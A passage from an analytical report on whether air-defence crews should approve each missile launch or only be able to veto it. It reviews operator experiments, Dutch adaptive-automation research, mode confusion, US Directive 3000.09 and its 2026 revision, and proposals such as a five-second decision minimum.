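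In the busy sessions, people using the active display had the lowest overall mission scores, and the other three groups were about equal. Users of the active display kept asking headquarters to postpone strikes to avoid busy periods that might never have come, and the requests added to their work. This looks like a poor result for that particular scheduling aid more than for consent, since people who fired by hand with the plain timeline did as well as people with the veto. Cummings and Mitchell, however, present it as a poor result for consent.

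Overloaded participants either concentrated on some of their drones or tried to manage them all. One operator who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three targets. Another who tried to manage all four left one circling for almost five minutes and missed six targets. In air defence, the engagement mode would determine what happened to tracks an operator set aside.

### Whether operators judge equally well

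*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared management by consent with management by exception in a drone simulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and people with a human-factors background checked images for targets and handled secondary tasks. Reynolds found no significant differences in performance, workload or situation awareness.

| Experiment | Performance and errors | Workload, awareness and trust |
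|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002 | Better under consent | Awareness ratings and trust higher under consent |
| Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2004 | No difference, on the more specific account | No difference in awareness |
| Cummings and Mitchell | No significant difference in wrong strikes | Awareness of current events highest with a veto, but not significantly |
| Reynolds | No significant difference | No significant difference in workload or awareness |

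These results don't establish that operators judge equally well in both modes, because a small experiment can miss a real difference. Suppose operators catch 70 percent of wrong targets under consent and 50 percent under exception, a gap that would matter greatly in a war. An experiment would need about 93 independent wrong targets in each mode to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. Cummings and Mitchell had about 15 wrong targets for each display.

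Only one experiment found a clear difference between the modes. It favoured consent, but a follow-up apparently failed to reproduce the result. Saad and Meyer's finding that people contribute less when they supervise a decision also suggests an advantage for consent. None of these results suggests that a veto makes people better at recognising wrong targets. An acceptable working assumption is therefore that operators judge equally well in both modes, though if they don't, those with a veto probably judge worse.

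Averaging over easy and hard conditions could hide an effect of the mode. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, tested both modes at several ratios of operators to drones because they expected the best ratio to depend on the mode. This expectation is sensible because the default matters only when a prompt goes unanswered. An operator with one drone can answer every prompt, while an operator with several may miss some. But Liu and colleagues defined consent as the operator selecting the next task and exception as the computer selecting it. Choosing the next task is a different job from deciding whether a proposed shot is a mistake, so even a large effect in their experiment would be weak evidence about vetoing a launch.

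There is also little support for the idea that more automation always makes people faster. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a test in which participants rerouted one or three simulated drones. They took longer with high automation because they spent time checking an aid they knew to be imperfect. A crew might also take longer if it carefully checked the system's decisions before choosing whether to veto them.

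### From drone operators to missile crews

The strike-drone participants had something to do every few minutes, and headquarters cancelled a target two or three times in each half-hour. By contrast, a Patriot battery in 2003 averaged one engagement every 109 days. The experiments therefore test how people use a veto when they are busy and know that errors are coming, but hardly test vigilance. A veto depends on the operator noticing that something is about to happen, so the experiments probably make management by exception look better than it would on a long, quiet watch.

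Other differences could make a real crew either more or less careful than the participants. A trained crew knows its system far better than a student with two hours' practice, and somebody who might kill a pilot has more reason to check than somebody competing for a $50 prize. But the drone operators were not under attack, and missing a target only lowered their score. A missile crew that hesitates may die, and fear could push it towards approving shots or failing to veto them.

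The effect of workload is more likely to carry over than the comparison between the modes. It was large enough to show up among only 12 people, and it doesn't depend on the use of drones. To compare the modes for its own crews, an army would have to test them on the same mislabelled tracks in both modes, with equal time to respond. It would also need to record which tracks each operator examined, because failing to examine a track requires a different remedy from misjudging it after examination.

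### Waiting before automatic fire

Some designs try to combine the default of exception with the thinking time of consent. The simplest is a delay, such as Patriot's operator override time of up to 30 seconds. In the earlier Patriot example, the unit had set this to ten seconds. Suppose that raising it to 30 gives the operator the same 0.9 chance of deciding in time as under consent. With the silence model's other inputs unchanged, the three arrangements compare as follows:

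| Arrangement | Fires on a wrong target | Fires on a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, 35 seconds to approve | 63% | 88.2% |
| Exception, 10 seconds to veto | 88% | 99.2% |
| Exception, 30 seconds to veto | 73% | 98.2% |

The longer delay prevents 15 wrongful shots per 100 wrong targets but loses one shot per 100 real threats. On these numbers, a unit that has already decided on automatic fire should nearly always use the longer delay.

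The table counts launches, not hits. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, two tries succeed 91 percent of the time. A unit that waits too long for a second try therefore loses 21 percentage points, far more than the one point in the table. It could launch two interceptors together after the delay, but it would then use both even when one would have been enough. The delay does the least harm when the geometry allows only one try anyway.

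A fixed delay also works badly against some targets. In the ship example, ten seconds is too long for the fast missile but uses only a small part of the 62 seconds available against the slow one. Tying the delay to the deadline would be better, so that the system waits for a person as long as it safely can and fires only if nobody has answered.

In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski of the Dutch defence laboratory TNO describe a form of automation for warships that they call local aiding. The system steps in on a single track that the crew has missed or put off, such as a hostile missile that nobody has engaged by a certain distance, or a track still unidentified when it crosses an "identification safety range". They regard local aiding as a safety net for exceptional cases, and suggest that designers can usually express the time left as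 a range from the ship.

Range is only a rough substitute for time. In the ship example, the last useful launch comes when the fast missile is 10.4 km away and when the slow one is 6.7 km away. A trigger set at 6.7 km would be about four seconds too late for the fast missile. A trigger at 10.4 km would work for both but would cut the crew's time against the slow missile from 62 seconds to 49. That loss is modest for such a simple rule, and a computer that has each track's speed can avoid it.

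A system that waits until the deadline still fires by default, so whether this safety net is worth having depends on the same comparison as for automatic fire in general.

### Different modes for different targets

A second design requires the operator's approval to engage some kinds of target and gives the operator only a veto for others. Aegis doctrine statements can set this up. The design has the same weakness as Patriot's separate setting for ballistic missiles, which is that if the system misclassifies a target, it also applies the wrong mode.

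People who plan such systems tend to favor designs that mix levels of automation. *Designing by Degree*, a paper on uncrewed naval vessels, reports domain experts' views on three patterns of delegation. Two used a uniform approach, and the third varied the level of automation across the stages of a decision. The experts thought the mixed pattern best reflected operational, regulatory and technical realities, but they judged it as a design, without operating it under pressure.

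Ruff and Calhoun report an experiment in which participants supervised several simulated drones, assigning them new imaging tasks and then rerouting them. The researchers set the automation high or low for each job. Participants finished both jobs faster when the two levels matched. They reported a fairly light workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and harder tasks. Participants again did better on several tasks when the levels matched, and the researchers found further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set.

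The experiment mixed modes across successive steps of one job, whereas a crew that approves shots at aircraft and vetoes shots at missiles mixes them across targets. The experiment is more relevant to a Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode with automatic identification, where the computer identifies a target by itself and then waits for a person before firing. An operator could easily assume that somebody had checked the hostile label. Splitting the modes by target class might cause less confusion if the display marked each track with its mode, but Ruff and Calhoun's results give a reason to test that before relying on it.

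### The Dutch system for switching by workload

In the third design, called adaptive automation, the division of work changes during the battle. The machine takes on more work when the operator is overloaded and hands it back when the workload falls. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft developed a version for a warship's command centre in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (2009).

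The operator and the computer each keep a separate picture of every track, including its classification and identity. The computer always completes its own picture, even when the operator is working on the same track. The level of automation determines what the system does with the computer's view:

| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its view when asked | The operator's view stands |
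| CONSENT | Also points out where the two views differ | The operator's view stands |
| VETO | Acts on its own view and tells the operator | The computer's view takes effect |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely | The computer's view takes effect |

At the Dutch CONSENT level, the computer points out a disagreement but does not necessarily propose an action and wait for permission, so the level is not quite management by consent. VETO is close to management by exception. The default reverses between these neighbouring levels, as it does between the two engagement modes.

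The levels apply to each task and each track separately. When the operator falls behind, the system can take over the identification of some tracks without switching the whole ship to automatic. The crew also sets limits beforehand, which Arciszewski and colleagues call working agreements. A captain could let the computer go as high as SYSTEM for classifying airliners but never above CONSENT for firing at aircraft. When the crew is overloaded, the computer would then take over routine work and leave the crew more time for the decisions to shoot. This seems a much better use of switching than handing the launch to the computer, provided the computer makes few mistakes in that routine work.

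### How a computer can tell that the operator is overloaded

A system that switches according to workload has to measure workload. In an earlier paper, *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control* (2007), de Greef and Arciszewski tried using the operator's reaction time. Whenever the computer had new evidence that contradicted the operator's picture, it sent a signal and timed the reply. They applied the method to existing recordings of eight Dutch warfare officers. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average, and the rule called for more automation whenever a reply took longer than 35.9 seconds.

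The three-second margin is the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average rather than how much individual replies vary. Many ordinary replies will therefore exceed the threshold. In one scenario, the officer was slower than the allowed band on 7 of 21 signals, so a third of the replies would have triggered a call for help.

The method is also slow. Those 21 signals came about 70 seconds apart on average, and a typical reply took half a minute. The fast missile in the ship example leaves nine seconds, so the engagement would be over before the computer had measured anything. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that reaction time was not enough by itself. They proposed adding the number of tracks, the number that are ambiguous, and the number that will soon enter the operator's sector, which the computer can predict from their courses.

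The later work tested parts of this combined measure. In one experiment, 18 students handled scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, and reported a heavier workload as the number rose. In another, four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked at a realistic console through two kinds of 20-minute scenario, one with more hard-to-identify tracks than the other. With more of these tracks, they answered signals more slowly and left more tracks waiting, but did not report a heavier workload. They seem to have kept the work comfortable by paying attention to a smaller area around the ship. One admitted that he should have rated his workload at the maximum for much of the time, since he had not got everything done. A system that relied on operators to report overload would have missed this.

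The same result points to a danger in switching the engagement mode by reaction time. Both the officers and the computer classed more tracks as ambiguous in the scenarios that slowed the officers. A system that switched to automatic fire when replies were slow would therefore tend to do so when its own labels were least certain. In the silence model, by contrast, hesitation over ambiguous tracks favoured consent, and only silence during a large raid favoured exception. A switching design should therefore treat the number of tracks and their ambiguity as separate factors, and only the number should ever move a weapon towards automatic fire.

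### What the naval evaluation found

The Dutch group also compared the adaptive system with a fixed one. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an evaluation with eight naval officers in a realistic command-centre simulation, apparently the trial with the warfare officers and assistants. Adaptive automation improved efficiency by 60 percent overall and by 65 percent in the more complicated scenarios, and the researchers found no harmful side effects. De Greef and Arciszewski report that trust and perceived workload did not differ between the two versions.

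That is a large gain, and the participants do this job at sea. But the evaluation compared a system that adapts with one that doesn't, so it can't show whether VETO was better or worse than CONSENT. Most of the work was classifying and identifying contacts during embargo and peacekeeping missions, where mistakes had minor consequences and the operator could correct them. A test with eight people and a few short scenarios would also be unlikely to reveal a rare error, such as someone misunderstanding at a bad moment who was in charge of a track. The evaluation supports letting a computer take over part of the picture-building when a crew is busy, but it doesn't support letting the computer decide when a missile launch stops needing approval.

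### Losing track of the mode

Switching modes during a watch can change what a weapon system does when its operator does not respond. Operators are therefore more likely to be wrong about the mode than a crew with a fixed mode, who have to learn only once what happens if they do nothing. The tactical director near Karbala apparently made this mistake in 2003.

This kind of mistake does most harm to good operators. Suppose an operator always decides in time and catches 90 percent of wrong targets, so that in automatic mode the weapon fires on 10 percent of them. Now suppose that one time in ten the operator thinks the system is waiting for approval, and so never presses anything to stop it. The weapon fires on every wrong target in those cases, and the overall figure rises to

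0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%

Wrongful engagements have almost doubled. For an operator who catches only 30 percent of wrong targets, the same confusion raises the share of wrong targets engaged from 70 to 73 percent. If the operator instead believed that the weapon would fire by itself when it needed approval, it would fail to fire at one real threat in ten.

Workload-based switching makes both mistakes more likely, because the mode changes when the operator is busiest and least likely to read a message about it. If the workload keeps crossing the threshold, the mode could also flip back and forth within minutes. Designers can reduce this by setting a much lower threshold for switching back than for the original switch.

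Designers could also make a crew's silence matter less. If the console accepted both "engage" and "hold" in either mode, and crews learned to press one of them for every track they had judged, a decision would have the same effect in both modes. The default would then apply only to tracks that nobody had judged. This would require an extra button press for each refusal under consent and each approval under exception. A crew would have time for that against a few aircraft, but perhaps not in a raid.

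Having people switch modes avoids unannounced changes, but de Greef and Arciszewski point out that an overloaded operator would probably neglect the extra task. They think a colleague or supervisor could more feasibly judge when the operator needs help, supported by workload measurements. This could be the tactical director in a Patriot unit or the tactical action officer on an Aegis ship. Everyone else at a console would still need to be told that the mode had changed.

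## Rules on when a veto is enough

US policy does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist. They are referring to the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which governs how the US armed forces develop and use weapons that can select their own targets. The department issued the first version in 2012.

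### How the directive sorts the two modes

Management by consent roughly matches the directive's semi-autonomous category, and management by exception roughly matches its operator-supervised one. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its computer may find, track, identify and rank targets, and time the shot, as long as the operator controls the decision to select. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. If operators can step in and end an engagement, the department calls the weapon operator-supervised but still counts it as autonomous.

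The mode setting does not always determine whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous. When a Patriot battery is in automatic mode with manual identification and a weapons control status of tight, the computer fires only on tracks that a person has marked hostile. A semi-autonomous weapon may time its own shots, so a lawyer could argue that this battery qualifies because the person selected the target and the computer only chose when to fire. Another lawyer could reply that identifying an aircraft as hostile is not the same as deciding to shoot it down.

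An Aegis captain who activates an Auto-Special doctrine statement cannot make that argument, because the statement approves a class of targets in advance. The department specifies that a particular flight of enemy aircraft is a "specific target group" but a general class or type of target is not. The resulting fire is autonomous under the directive, however carefully the captain chose the conditions.

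Weapons in both categories must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never clearly defined "appropriate", but since the standard also covers semi-autonomous weapons, a button marked ENGAGE can't be enough to meet it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government likewise argued that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgment. That operator's weapon is still semi-autonomous by definition, however, so it doesn't need the department's most demanding review.

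Other provisions address the quality of operators' decisions more directly. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and the display must make clear which actions operators have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Such a display might have shown the tactical director near Karbala in 2003 that a launcher would fire once it was made ready.

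### The exemption for local defence

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a similar approval before fielding. A weapon with both modes counts as autonomous for this purpose. But the department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft, or staffed bases, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", if the targets are materiel. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx fit that description closely. For these weapons, the department in effect treats an operator's veto as enough, though its rules on testing, training and judgment still apply.

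The exemption depends on how little time there is and how many threats arrive, but neither determines which default is better in the silence model. A battery in empty airspace and one under a busy friendly air route could both qualify, though the share of flagged tracks that are real threats could differ greatly between them. The restriction to materiel targets does not help much either, because a jet is materiel even when it carries a pilot, and the directive does not explicitly exclude crewed aircraft.

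The department does require safeguards that match the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which should mean stricter safeguards where friendly aircraft are flying. It also recognises that holding fire has drawbacks. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and rejects lowering the risk "by never engaging targets".

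The 2023 revision added an exemption that lets operator-supervised weapons defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels without the senior review, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. This exemption is harder to justify because a missed engagement usually does less harm when no crew is aboard, which should weaken the case for automatic fire.

Commanders may not use an exempted weapon for other purposes without specific approval. Read strictly, this rule would stop a crew with several minutes of warning from leaving automatic mode on against a single slow drone. But the department does not define "time-critical" in seconds, so the people bound by the rule will often be the ones interpreting it.

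The department's definition of supervision is also loose. Operators must be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That makes sense for a weapon engaging many targets. But when a single interceptor is flying at a friendly jet, the first shot can do all the damage, so being able to prevent a second doesn't protect the pilot.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the latest confirmed text is still the January 2023 version.

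The memorandum leaves open whether operators should approve shots or only be able to stop them. Its main aim is faster adoption of AI. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, and an operator with a veto could have that ability. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would protect service members if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update of the definitions.

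The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee added new rules to its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or terminate its operation, and receive adequate monitoring data. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets.

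The committee's draft would make the power to intervene, which is a veto, the legal minimum. The committee went much further only for nuclear weapons, where the draft would ban any use of AI or autonomy in decisions to launch or detonate them. The draft would also create a repository for failures and near misses, which could be more useful to air defence than another definition because close calls that end safely rarely get as much scrutiny as shootdowns.

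### Whether five seconds would be enough

In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI proposes that Congress require by law that human operators have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission demanded it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exclude defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay.

The waiting period that ARI presents as a way to make semi-autonomous operation the norm does not change the default. If the operator does nothing for five seconds, the weapon still fires, which is management by exception. A Patriot unit could comply by setting its operator override time to five seconds. To ensure that a human approves the launch, Congress would have to require someone to take a positive action first.

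The evidence for the figure is weak. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven. One of the studies it cites for this tested drivers in a laboratory study of automated driving. Unlike a driver, who can see the other cars directly, a weapon operator sees a symbol that may be mislabeled.

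ARI also argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. If so, its own five-second minimum would guarantee nothing. The Red Sea captains' accounts suggest that this is too pessimistic for an expert crew deciding to fire on a real missile, but they are little evidence of how well such a crew would recognize a friend in that time.

The historical example, the 2003 Tornado shootdown, does not support the proposal either. ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. That is twelve times the proposed minimum, and the crew still fired.

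A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much a five-second delay might achieve. Suppose half of all checks take longer than 8 seconds and about two thirds take between 5 and 13 seconds (a log-normal distribution). As in the silence model, an operator who finishes a check catches three in ten wrong targets. The weapon fires when the delay ends unless the operator has vetoed the shot.

| Delay before automatic fire | Checks finished in time | Wrongful shots stopped, per 100 wrong targets |
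|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 17% | 5 |
| 7 s | 39% | 12 |
| 10 s | 67% | 20 |
| 15 s | 90% | 27 |
| 30 s | Almost 100% | 30 |

Five seconds is too short here because a typical check takes longer. If four tracks arrived together and shared the same five seconds, the operator would probably not finish checking any of them. Beyond 15 seconds, more time adds little, and better information would help more.

The exclusion for time-critical defence is sensible, since five seconds would use more than half the window against the fast missile in the ship example. But it would probably exempt many of the air-defence engagements that ARI uses to argue for the law. The remaining engagements would mostly involve slower targets, against which a weapon could often wait 15 or 30 seconds with little disadvantage. Five seconds therefore looks too short for most of the cases it would cover.

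ARI accepts that time is only a precondition, and that operators also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question recommendations. A legal minimum would still have some value, because it would rule out an override time of zero wherever the exclusion did not apply and require anyone who wanted to fire with no decision window to justify it.

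### Judgement before activation

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, that the Pentagon worries too much about what an operator can do once a weapon is active. He says that people already exercise control when they design a weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, and that policy should define appropriate judgement across that whole process.

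Deveraux's framework has four parts. People who plan for and use autonomous weapons would need certified training. Commanders would have to complete set planning steps before using one. They would also work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission, such as limits on targets and situations. After an unintended engagement, investigators would follow a fixed procedure and share what they learned, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps. Deveraux argues that if trained staff have properly planned a lawful engagement, that planning supplies the judgement needed to launch, so a veto would be enough and sometimes even that wouldn't be needed.

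The Tornado shootdown supports this argument. A planning checklist could have caught the overly broad missile criteria and the missing Mode 1 codes, and tighter criteria might have saved the aircraft in either engagement mode.

USS Gettysburg is a harder case for him. Planners could have prepared for the faulty IFF, but they could not have known where each jet would be at the moment of firing. Somebody had to receive that information and be able to act on it.

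Deveraux also goes too far in claiming that humans are always in control of such weapons because they design them and assign their missions. The same would be true of a weapon that nobody could stop, so this claim doesn't help anyone choose between requiring approval, allowing a veto and doing neither. He treats interception of incoming missiles separately, as "human-machine teaming" and a generally accepted necessity, so his argument leaves out much of air defence.

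### Whether control is already nominal

That general acceptance worries Bode and Watts. They argue that decades of automation in air defence have made a reduced human role seem normal, to the point where operators mostly approve the machine's decisions. If governments treat this as adequate human control, they may accept the same low standard for other weapons. The Pentagon's exemption for local defence shows how such a practice can become a written rule.

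Under their conditions for meaningful control, as ARI summarises them, operators must understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of deferring to it. Neither engagement mode guarantees any of these. The crew that shot down the Tornado could apparently refuse to fire, but it lacked at least the last two.

Bode and Watts's conclusion is too sweeping if it means that operators in air defence no longer matter. Alpha Battery's refusal to fire on the second F/A-18 in 2003 is a counterexample, if Riggs's sources are right. Its officers had more time than those in the battery that fired. This supports the argument that control depends on conditions, but it also shows that some crews have had the conditions they needed.

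### The UN talks

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for about a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Deveraux wrote in January 2026 that governments had reached no consensus on how much influence a human must have over an engagement, or on what must happen before anyone activates such a weapon. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations wanted regulation or a ban.

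According to Human Rights Watch (2023), dozens of countries had shown interest by 2023 in a treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would prohibit those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would regulate the rest to ensure that people keep such control.

A requirement for "meaningful" control would not by itself settle the choice between approval and veto. If "meaningful" means roughly what Bode and Watts mean by it, a crew with a veto, 30 seconds to use it and a clear display might meet the requirement, while a crew that approves every proposal out of habit would not. A government that thinks control requires a positive decision about each target could read the same words as a ban on management by exception. The prohibition on targeting people would probably not affect most air defence, since its targets are missiles and aircraft, though it is unclear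 how it would apply to crewed aircraft.

### Which rules depend on the mode

| Rule or proposal | What it depends on | Is a veto enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's semi-autonomous category | Mode | No, an operator must select the target |
| Pentagon's exemption for local defence | Mode and purpose | Yes, against materiel in time-critical or saturation attacks |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Quality of the decision | Sometimes |
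| Senate committee's draft | Ability to intervene, and information | Yes, if operators can supervise properly |
| Five-second minimum | Time | Yes, after five seconds |
| War College framework | Quality of planning | Yes, if the planning was sound |
| "Meaningful human control" | Quality of control | Disputed |

Rules about the mode are easier to enforce than rules about quality because an inspector can read a switch setting, although they would also have to check the launchers on a Patriot battery or the key on an Aegis ship. Rules about quality come closer to what protects a friendly pilot, but a commander can claim to have met them without offering proof.

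Deliberately including friendly aircraft among the proposed targets in exercises would provide some of that proof. But none of these rules sets a pass mark for such a test, so a crew that approves every friendly aircraft as a target can still count as a human in the loop.
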